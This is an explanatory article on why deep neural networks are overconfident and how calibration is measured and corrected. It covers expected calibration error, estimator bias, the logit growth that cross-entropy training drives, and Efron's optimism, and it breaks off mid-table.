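# Overconfidence in Deep Neural Networks: Why They Underestimate Their Errors and How This Is Corrected

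## What does it mean for a network to be overconfident, and how is it measured?

A deep neural network is a program built from many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers for a large collection of examples. Many networks are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a scan. A classifier also gives a probability for its answer, called its confidence. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, and underconfident when it is lower. Networks that predict a number instead of a class can also be overconfident, with error bars so narrow that the true value falls inside them less often than it should. Statisticians call the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the error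 bars the coverage.

Weather forecasters checked stated probabilities against outcomes long before machine learning existed. Interest in the subject for deep networks grew rapidly in 2017, when *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that the large image and text classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike the small networks of a decade earlier. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 ways of measuring the problem, with about ten new ones proposed every year since 2017.

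A network's confidence matters because people act on it. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes how medical scans on which the network has low confidence go to a physician, while the rest may go without human review. In such a system, a physician might review a mistake made at a confidence of 0.6 but not one made at 0.99, so an overconfident network leaves more of its mistakes unchecked.

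### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network answers with the first class at a confidence of 0.84. Doubling all three logits doesn't change the answer but raises the confidence to 0.98. The order of the logits determines the answer, but the confidence also depends on their scale, so a network can rank the classes correctly and still have the wrong confidence. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, changes only the scale by dividing every logit by one fitted number.

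Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. It is therefore low for confident right answers and very high for confident wrong ones. If one of two classes is the right answer for 80% of inputs of a certain kind, a network that gives that class a probability of 0.80 has an average loss of 0.50 on those inputs. The average loss rises to 0.64 at a probability of 0.95 and to 0.93 at 0.99. The expected loss is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result that Guo and colleagues restate.

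The usual loss penalizes overconfidence in the sense that it raises the expected loss on new cases. But training lowers the loss on a fixed set of examples that the network sees repeatedly, so the network can still become overconfident on new cases.

Researchers divide labelled data into three separate sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the calibration set to correct the confidence afterwards, and the test set only to measure the result. Papers often call the calibration set the validation set, and often also use it to choose training settings. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. Overconfidence must be measured on images outside the training set because a network that has fitted every training example gets them all right, so a confidence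 close to 1 is accurate on those examples. The overconfidence appears only on new images.

### Calibration, and the error rate that confidence implies

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p is right, and if this holds for every p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) measures overconfidence at a confidence level p by subtracting the network's accuracy at that level from p. If answers given at 0.9 are right 80% of the time, the difference is +0.1 and the network is overconfident at that level. A negative difference means it is underconfident. The same network can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

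If a network is calibrated at every confidence level, its accuracy over many cases equals its average confidence. Its expected number of errors is then the sum, over all predictions, of one minus the confidence. An overconfident network makes more errors than this sum.

Bai and colleagues cite a WideResNet (an image classifier with unusually wide layers) from the 2017 experiments that had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but a test accuracy of 72%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that confidence implies about 1,300 errors, fewer than half of the roughly 2,800 the network made. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, because with 10,000 images, chance moves the measured accuracy by only about half a percentage point. However, this is one network from 2017, and the size of its gap is weak evidence about networks trained differently.

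The average can also conceal the problem. Suppose a network gives half its answers with 0.9 confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 0.6 confidence and gets 70% right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. But the more confident answers are wrong twice as often as their confidence implies, so someone who reviews only the less confident answers will miss more errors than they expect.

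With more than two classes, Lane distinguishes three standards for which probabilities have to be right. The weakest and most common applies only to the class with the highest probability. A stricter one applies to the probabilities of each class separately, and the strictest requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, show why the first may not be enough with the example of a diagnostic system that gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of something from a long list of other conditions. The 10% may well determine the treatment, but checking only the top answer doesn't test it. Most of the evidence on overconfidence nevertheless concerns the top answer, and "confidence" here means the probability of that answer.

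### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Confidence is continuous, so a test set rarely contains many predictions at exactly 0.83. Researchers therefore usually sort predictions into bins, such as 0.80 to 0.85, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. A calibrated network's points lie along the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Lane recommends placing each point at the average confidence of its bin, since the middle of the bin can be misleading when predictions cluster near one end. Lane's example diagram also has error bars, which show how uncertain each accuracy is. The plain diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

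The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, by averaging the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. A small example with 100 predictions in two bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Errors expected | Errors made |
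|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 14 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.11 (weighted) | 17 | 28 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Most of it comes from the confident group, which contained four times as many errors as its confidence implied. In the less confident group, confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.05.

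In this example the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy (0.83 − 0.72). The two are equal whenever no bin is underconfident. If some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, the ECE is larger, because taking absolute values keeps the gaps from cancelling. Guo and colleagues measured the WideResNet's ECE at 15.0%, the same as its average confidence minus its accuracy (87% − 72%), so it must have been overconfident across practically the whole range of confidence.

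Their results also show that calibration and accuracy are only loosely related. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, an old five-layer design, had a test error of 44.9% and an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer ResNet had a lower error of 27.8% but a higher ECE of 16.5%. A low ECE is also hard to interpret without the error rate. On a collection of photographed house numbers, one network had an ECE of only 0.44%, but it misclassified only 1.98% of the images, which left little room for a larger gap. Guo and colleagues point out that the ratio of ECE to error was comparable to that on other datasets.

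Applications where the worst case matters can use the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. It was 33% for the WideResNet. A single bin with few samples can determine this value, and Guo and colleagues warn that the metric is very sensitive to the binning and poorly suited to small test sets.

### Why a calibrated network can still be useless

If a collection of pictures is half dogs and half cats, a network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 for every picture is perfectly calibrated, as Kumar, Liang and Ma remark, but uninformative. It lacks refinement, which means its predictions don't separate cases with different outcomes. Measuring calibration alone doesn't reveal this problem.

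Proper scoring rules register both. A scoring rule is a loss for probabilities, and it is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss (strictly proper if nothing else does as well). Cross-entropy is one. The Brier score is another: it squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into a part for calibration and parts for how much the forecasts tell about the outcome, a result previously known for the Brier score. In the form now common in machine learning there are two parts:

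expected loss = calibration error + refinement error

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) give the two parts a practical meaning in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Each of the network's output probabilities can be replaced with another, based only on its original value. The calibration error is the most that such a replacement rule can lower the loss, and the refinement error is the loss that remains after the best replacement.

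In the table above, the score for each answer is the squared difference between its confidence and 1 if it was right, or 0 if it was wrong. The average over the 100 predictions is 0.2065. The best relabelling changes 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.65 to 0.60, which lowers the score to 0.192. The original score therefore splits into a calibration error of 0.0145, which relabelling removes, and a refinement error of 0.192, which remains. A second network that also gets 72 answers right but always states a confidence of 0.72 has no calibration error. It scores 0.2016, better than the first network's original 0.2065, even though it gives safe and doubtful answers the same confidence. After relabelling, the first network has the better score. Relabelling can correct this kind of overconfidence, but it cannot make the second network's confidence distinguish safe answers from doubtful ones.

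In practice, a correction may improve the calibration score but reduce refinement. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*. A tumour classifier's "malignant" verdicts are right 70% of the time on held-out cases, so an engineer assigns each of them a probability of 0.7. The calibration score is now good, but the probabilities no longer distinguish true alarms from false ones. They report that common calibration methods often reduce refinement, which they measure by how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, but their own results are more mixed. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, label smoothing (training on softened labels) lowered the ranking score from 94.0 to 92.1 and one other calibration method lowered it to 93.0, but five others raised it. Dividing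 all logits by a constant doesn't change the network's accuracy or, with two classes, its refinement.

### What a limited test set hides

All these measures are estimates from a finite number of cases, and ECE can be quite misleading when bins contain few predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network has a bin with 25 predictions at 0.9 confidence. The expected number of correct answers is 22.5, so even the nearest possible results, 22 or 23, give a gap of 0.02 between accuracy and confidence. The average absolute gap is about 0.05. Because ECE averages absolute gaps, chance errors in different bins don't cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated network with bins like this one would have an ECE of about 0.05 from chance alone. With 2,500 predictions per bin, the figure would be about 0.005.

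Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested the ECE by simulation. They drew confidence values from the distribution found in a real image classifier, drew right and wrong answers so that calibration was perfect, and computed the ECE of samples of 200 using the customary 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. The bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models and shrinks as true miscalibration grows. This is a problem because the models one most wants to compare are those that a correction has already brought close to calibration.

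There is a second bias, in the opposite direction. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.85 and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.95 and are right 85% of the time. The bin's averages are 0.90 and 0.90, and the gap of 0.10 that affects every single prediction has vanished. Kumar and colleagues proved that with unlimited data binning can never overstate the calibration error, and that in contrived cases it can report zero when the true error is 0.49 or more. They also found the effect in practice. For an image classifier whose confidence they had already corrected, 15 bins indicated a calibration error of about 0.02 on the ImageNet photographs, and finer bins showed that the true figure was at least double. (They used the root-mean-square version of the error, and report similar findings for ECE.)

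Using too few bins hides calibration error, and using too many creates apparent error where there is none. With a fixed number of bins, the estimate does not converge to the true error as data accumulate. According to *Can we trust our models?* (2026), it does converge if the bins shrink as the data grow and accuracy varies smoothly with confidence. The smoothness assumption looks reasonable for most networks, but Kumar and colleagues object that nobody can verify it in practice.

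The proposed replacements attack one or both of the biases:

- Bins with equal numbers of predictions, in place of bins of equal width. Modern classifiers crowd most of their predictions near 1, which leaves the lower equal-width bins almost empty. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal numbers in every comparison based on real classifiers.
- A debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took over from meteorology. It squares the gap in each bin and subtracts what chance would contribute, a(1 − a)/(n_b − 1), where a is the observed accuracy in the bin. To reach a given precision the ordinary estimator needs a number of cases proportional to the number of bins, the debiased one a number proportional to its square root.
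- A sweep over bin numbers, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues: keep adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, then stop. For ten trained networks they asked which of three corrections each measure would select. The sweep agreed with their best estimate of the truth seven times, ordinary ECE three times.
- Smoothing, which replaces the bins with a moving average over neighbouring confidence values.

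The newest proposal, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), uses no bins. It fits a correction to the confidence values on one part of the test data and measures how much that correction improves a suitable score on the rest. A poor correction can only make the improvement smaller, so the estimate is on average a lower bound, and a positive estimate means the network is miscalibrated, unless it is due to chance. The method also splits the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which ordinary ECE cannot do. In tests on two-class problems with known calibration error, most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same points overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for variants of the new method.

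The drawback is that the estimate tends to be too low. It was typically 84% of the true error for two classes and about 72% for more classes. Plain ECE with equal-sized bins did about as well in the two-class case, and all the classifiers worked on tables of data, not images or text, so the matter is not yet settled. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be free of bias even in the simplest setting, which suggests that researchers should probably stop looking for a single correct number.

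The size of a test set limits how small a miscalibration it can reveal. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only a miscalibration above 10% showed up reliably. The large gaps reported in 2017 are easily big enough to detect, but the difference between a correction that leaves an ECE of 1.2% and one that leaves 1.5% is often too small. With only a few hundred medical scans, even serious miscalibration can go unnoticed.

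Wrong test labels make overconfidence harder to measure, whichever estimator is used. In medical imaging, for example, physicians disagree about scans, and software that extracts diagnoses from written reports makes mistakes. If the network's answer is right but the label is wrong, the answer usually counts as an error, which makes the network look more overconfident than it is. Penso found that label noise harms methods for correcting confidence more than it harms training.

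### Data noise and model uncertainty

The general theorem in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), applied to a classifier, further divides the refinement error into two parts. The first comes from information in the input that was lost in producing the stated probability. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal forecaster who knew the whole input and the true probabilities. No model can reduce its loss below this second part.

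Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the data, such as a photograph too blurred to show whether the animal is a dog or a wolf, or a measurement from a faulty sensor. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about which model is right, and more data would reduce it. For example, we might assign heads a probability of 0.5 both for a coin that has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and for a coin that nobody has ever tossed. More tosses would barely change the estimate for the first coin, because it reflects noise, but a hundred tosses could change the estimate for the second considerably, because it reflects ignorance.

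*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) traces the uncertainty in a prediction to five sources: variation in the world, measurement error, the design of the network, randomness in training, and inputs the network was not meant for. Measurement error counts as data noise, while design and training contribute to model uncertainty. Inputs outside the training data fit these categories less neatly, and some researchers give them a third, distributional uncertainty. The boundary between data noise and model uncertainty also depends on what is held fixed. For example, taking more photographs will not remove blur if the camera stays the same, but using a better camera will.

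The distinction matters for overconfidence because a single softmax probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects, or whether it reflects both. Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well, but for a new image one gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.65. Averaging them gives 0.80, which partly accounts for uncertainty about the model, whereas the first network's 0.95 leaves it out. Such networks can disagree more when there are fewer training examples.

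### Two families of correction

Corrections for overconfidence fall roughly into two families. Model-based corrections change the network, its loss, or how several networks' predictions are combined. Examples include averaging the predictions of separately trained networks and using losses that discourage extreme probabilities. Data-based corrections add to, alter or resample the training data, or use held-out data, as temperature scaling does with its calibration set.

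Others classify the methods differently. Penso separates corrections made during training from those made afterwards. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) uses four groups: adjustment after training, regularisation (restraints that keep a network from fitting its examples too closely), uncertainty estimation, and combinations of these. The division into model and data methods is also a convenience, and several methods fit both categories. Temperature scaling adds a parameter to the network but sets its value using only held-out data. Label smoothing changes the labels, but is exactly equivalent to a change in the loss. An ensemble whose members each train on a different resampling of the examples also belongs to both categories.

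## Why does training push confidence above accuracy?

A large network can usually learn to classify all of its training examples correctly. After that, raising its confidence in those classifications always lowers the training loss, even if the network still gets many new cases wrong.

### What happens once every training example is right

Take the logits 4, 2 and 1 again. Multiplying all three by the same number changes the loss:

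| Logits multiplied by | Confidence | Loss if the first class is true | Loss if the second class is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.021 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.0026 | 6.00 |

If the model's answer is right, a larger multiplier always lowers the loss, though the reductions soon become tiny. If the second class is the true one, each step up in the multiplier adds about 2 to the loss.

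Training examples that the network still gets wrong hold its confidence down. Suppose a two-class network gives every answer with the same confidence and gets 90 of 100 training examples right. Its average training loss is lowest when that confidence is 0.9. If it gets all 100 right, the loss keeps falling as confidence approaches 1. Softmax never quite reaches 1, so the logits can keep growing indefinitely.

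Training in effect calibrates the network on the training set. If a network classifies every training image correctly with a confidence of 0.9, it is underconfident on those images, so further training raises its confidence. But if it classifies only 72% of new images correctly, it was already overconfident on them at 0.9. Berta and colleagues call this scenario archetypal in deep learning.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, put bounds on the effect. They use the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest of the other logits. When every training example has a positive margin, the accuracy in every bin is 1, so the ECE on the training set is just the average of one minus the confidence. They prove that it then satisfies

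Q / K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q

where K is the number of classes and Q is the average of e^(−margin) over the training examples. As the margins grow, Q shrinks towards zero and takes the training ECE with it. A misclassified test image has a negative margin, and no term in the training loss pushes that margin up. The network can become more and more certain of the wrong class.

### How fast the logits grow

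Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the speed of this growth for linear classifiers, which compute their score as a weighted sum of the inputs. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the fixed set of weights that separates the two classes with the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The weights and logits therefore grow without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of training time.

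The margin grows logarithmically because of the shape of the loss. For a correctly classified example with a large margin m, the slope of the loss is about e^(−m), so training increases the margin exponentially more slowly as the margin grows. At this rate, the margin grows like log t, where t is the number of training steps, and each additional unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

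The theorem assumes that the training set is separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. The loss must be smooth, fall towards zero without reaching it, and have an exponential tail, as the two-class cross-entropy does. The step size must be small and constant, and there can be no penalty on large weights, because with one the weights would settle at a finite size. The result holds for any starting point. Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for more than two classes, but they also show that with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent with adaptive steps, the weights can head in a different direction from ŵ.

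As a corollary, if ŵ misclassifies even one example in a validation set, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as log t. The error rate can improve while this happens, because the direction of the weights is still moving slowly towards ŵ.

Deep networks are not linear, and the theorem covers them only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. For a whole network, Soudry and colleagues offer an experiment. They trained a convolutional network, the usual type for images at the time, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs without regularisation:

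| Epoch (pass through the data) | Size of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Training for eighty times as many epochs only doubled the size of the weights, which is roughly consistent with logarithmic growth. The validation loss more than doubled, while the error fell by over a quarter. The loss was already rising between epochs 50 and 100, when the network still got some training examples wrong. A network can therefore become overconfident without perfectly separating the training data. It only has to do better on the training set than on new data, since the loss pulls its confidence towards the training accuracy.

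Soudry and colleagues concluded that practitioners should use validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. This is sensible advice for accuracy, but following it tends to produce a network that is already overconfident.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers trained on noisy labels, with so many input dimensions that the training set is separable anyway. They proved that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of training data grows, whereas if gradient descent runs to convergence, the expected loss on new cases is infinite and the gap between predicted and true probabilities does not close. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the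 theorem shows only that a good stopping point exists.

### Small networks in 2005, deep networks in 2017

Neural networks once had a good reputation for calibration. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training cases for each. The neural networks' reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely. Correcting the networks' probabilities after training seemed to help a little on only one problem, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana thought it might do slight harm on the others.

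That result is slightly weaker than its reputation suggests. For the diagrams, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and picked the best-calibrated one for each problem, so the diagrams don't show whether a typical network was well calibrated. Their problems also had only two classes and at most 200 input attributes, which makes them hard to compare with classifying photographs into 100 classes.

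Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found the old LeNet much better calibrated than the 110-layer ResNet. To find out what had changed, they varied four features of the networks:

- Depth. With 64 filters (pattern detectors) per layer, deeper ResNets had a much higher ECE, although depth could lower the classification error.
- Width. At a fixed depth of 14 layers, adding filters also raised the ECE substantially. Even the smallest networks in these comparisons were somewhat miscalibrated.
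- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training to keep them in a steady range. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate and worse calibrated, whether the learning rate was low or high.
- Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. More of it improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the point where accuracy was best.

By then, all four had been changing in the harmful direction. Networks had become deeper and wider, batch normalisation was common, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones.

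Three of the four findings fit the account above. Deeper and wider networks fit the training set more easily, and weight decay limits how far the logits can grow. The role of batch normalisation is less clear, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its effect on the final predictions is difficult to determine. They also write that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these factors. Changing a network's depth, for example, changes its capacity, how quickly it learns and how accurate it becomes, and their experiments don't separate these effects.

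### Better answers, worse probabilities

Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence in the training curve of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 250, the test error and test cross-entropy both dropped immediately. The cross-entropy then got worse for the rest of training, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

A network can make fewer mistakes and still have a higher loss. For example, suppose that at first it gets 71 of 100 images right, giving the true class a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.1 on the 29 it gets wrong. The average loss is 0.83. Later it gets 73 right, with a probability of 0.97, but gives the true class only 0.01 on the 27 it gets wrong. The average loss is now 1.27. Nearly all of it comes from the 27 mistakes, because each mistake now adds twice as much to the loss as before.

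Guo and colleagues conclude that training makes the network more accurate but its probabilities less reliable. On this view, large networks overfit, but the overfitting appears in their probabilities rather than their error rate.

In later work, Berta and colleagues split the validation loss of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 into calibration error and refinement error at each epoch. Calibration error reached its minimum before the total loss did, while refinement error was still falling as the total loss rose. So at least in this network, the later epochs made the confidence scores less accurate even as the network got better at telling the classes apart.

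Berta and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which the two kinds of error separate cleanly. The inputs of two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, and a linear classifier tells them apart. The length of its weight vector, relative to the spread of the data, determines how confident it is. The vector's alignment with the ideal weights determines how well it distinguishes the classes. The classifier is calibrated exactly when these two quantities are equal. The overlap of the clouds limits the alignment, but training on separable data can lengthen the weight vector indefinitely. In this model, dividing all logits by the right number completely corrects the calibration.

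### Is size the cause?

After 2017, researchers commonly blamed overconfidence on the size of modern networks, and some newer evidence supports this. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) examined a network with eight exits, each of which can give an answer at a different depth. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 65.1% at the first exit to 74.9% at the last, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.2% to 13.9%, with one small dip. A smaller version of the same network was less overconfident, especially at the later exits.

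But size can't be the whole explanation. Morosini and colleagues trained the same 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for the same number of steps with four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. The test ECE was 8.1% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 2.0% with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low after a small disturbance. The better-calibrated network was also more accurate, at 85.0% against 75.2%, so accuracy and calibration need not conflict.

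Language models are stronger evidence against the explanation that model size causes overconfidence. They are far larger than the image classifiers of 2017, yet *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that all the base language models it tested were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. The paper attributes the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out data and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers focus on the error rate and often continue as the held-out loss gets worse.

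If multiplying all the logits by 0.9 would lower a network's loss on held-out data, the network is overconfident. A network at a minimum of that loss can't be overconfident in this way, because no such scaling would lower it further. This argument doesn't depend on the number of weights. It is theoretical rather than experimental, though, and language models differ from image classifiers in many other respects.

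One of those differences is how many times a network trains on each example. Berta and colleagues point out that large models often make a single pass through their data. Every example is then new to the network, so a network that becomes too confident is penalized on the next example. Image classifiers typically make hundreds of passes. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task using a smaller dataset, usually involves repeated passes, which bring back the risk of overconfidence.

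The evidence seems to fit best with the view that size makes overconfidence possible. A network has to be large enough, relative to its data, to do much better on the training set than on new cases. How overconfident it then becomes depends on how long training continues and on what limits the logits. Guo and colleagues compared networks of different sizes on one fixed dataset with many passes, conditions in which size should matter most.

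### When overconfidence appears

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration throughout training for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, and the language model Llama3-8B, which was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. In all three, the expected calibration error (ECE) on validation data reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally.

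The ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest fairly early in training, at epoch 60. It was higher at epoch 40, when the network was still inaccurate, and had risen again by epoch 200, when accuracy was at its best. The language model ended with an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 17.2%. If that error is all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 98.5%.

Xie and colleagues also examined which images account for the rise. They divided the CIFAR-10 images into certain and uncertain ones by the ResNet's confidence at epoch 60. Its confidence on the certain images stayed high throughout, while its confidence on the uncertain images gradually rose until it was almost as high.

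They then trained new networks with a penalty for departing from an earlier network's predictions and from the structure of its features (the internal description of an image that the last layer receives). On CIFAR-100, the final ECE was 9.2% with ordinary training, 6.2% with a later, more accurate network as the reference, and 1.3% with the early, well-calibrated one. The penalty was the same for both references, so the difference must come from what the later one had lost. This is better evidence than the curves alone because it involves an intervention.

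Morosini and colleagues compared ECE with the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In a small network with two hidden layers, ECE on the training data rose and fell with curvature. On test data, the relationship depended on the optimiser. The correlation over the course of training was 0.97 for stochastic gradient descent, 0.15 for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and −0.10 for the newer optimiser Muon.

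The Muon optimizer produced an extreme gap between training and test calibration. Its margins on the training examples were unusually large and its training ECE was close to zero, but its test ECE stayed high. High curvature therefore doesn't explain overconfidence in general, and a low training ECE may even be a sign of poor calibration on test data. These experiments use small networks because measuring curvature takes a lot of computation.

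### Which parts of the network carry it

The last layer is a plausible source of overconfidence, since it turns features into logits and its weights help set their scale. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) lowered the learning rate for this layer and changed nothing else in training. For a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, test cross-entropy fell from 2.98 to 1.08, and accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.5%.

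Better calibration explains only part of that gain. Dividing the ordinary network's logits by one fitted number lowered its cross-entropy to 1.78, so excessive scale accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.9 improvement. Most of the rest probably reflects a network that is better at the task. On CIFAR-10, the slow last layer and the division of logits each lowered cross-entropy from 0.64 to 0.38. The slow layer also reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point, so its whole benefit there could come from correcting the scale.

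Even so, the last layer may not be the source of the problem. Kalampalikis and colleagues tried adding a separate slow component after it, in one case a single number that rescales the logits, and for ResNets this worked about as well as slowing the last layer. On a vision transformer, only the slow last layer helped, modestly lowering cross-entropy from 0.81 to 0.76.

Kalampalikis and colleagues cite studies that link poor calibration to late layers that compress their input too much, discarding differences between images. The features in Xie and colleagues' ResNet changed during training in a way that fits this explanation. At epoch 60 they formed clear clusters, with the low-confidence images near the edges. By epoch 200 the clusters were tighter and the low-confidence images had almost disappeared. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of features with many more dimensions, and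 such plots can mislead.

If ambiguous images really do end up among the clear ones, rescaling can't fully repair the damage, because dividing all logits by one number can't separate the two groups again. Berta and colleagues found the opposite in their ResNet, where refinement was still improving after the loss had begun to rise. The two findings are hard to compare directly, since Xie and colleagues measured average confidence and the shape of the features, not refinement.

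## Why do networks underestimate their errors when data are scarce?

A network that fits its training data better than new data tends to be overconfident, and this gap in fit usually grows as training data become scarcer. Statisticians calculated the gap for simple models long before deep learning. In 1986 Bradley Efron named it optimism, meaning the expected amount by which a model's error on new outcomes exceeds its error on its training data.

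### Efron's formula

Suppose each observed outcome is a true mean plus noise, y_i = μ_i + ε_i, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². A model trained on n such outcomes produces a fitted value ŷ_i for each, and its training error is the average of (y_i − ŷ_i)². For comparison, keep the fitted values and draw a new outcome y*_i at each of the same inputs, with fresh noise. Expanding both squared errors around the true mean gives

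training outcome: E(y_i − ŷ_i)² = σ² + E(ŷ_i − μ_i)² − 2 Cov(y_i, ŷ_i)

new outcome: E(y*_i − ŷ_i)² = σ² + E(ŷ_i − μ_i)²

The covariance appears only in the first line. The model used y_i, noise included, to compute ŷ_i, so the fitted value partly follows the noise. It can't follow noise that didn't exist yet. Subtracting the first line from the second and averaging over the n examples gives

optimism = (2/n) × Σ_i Cov(y_i, ŷ_i)

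*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2021) gives this derivation, and *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) notes that it requires no assumptions about how the model was fitted. The more each fitted value varies with its own outcome, the more the training error underestimates the model's prediction error.

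For linear regression by least squares with d parameters, the covariances add up to dσ². If the true relationship is linear, n = 100, d = 50 and the noise variance σ² is 1, the optimism is (2/100) × 50 = 1. The squared distance between the fitted values and the true means averages d/n = 0.5, so the error on new outcomes is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the training error is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Because of the noise, even a perfect model would have an error of 1 on new outcomes, so the training error is lower than any model could achieve on them.

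The table below shows how the figures change with the number of examples when d stays at 50. The last column is for new inputs as well as new outcomes, and assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution.

| Training examples | Training error | Error on new outcomes, same inputs | Error at new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.17 | 1.83 | 6.56 |
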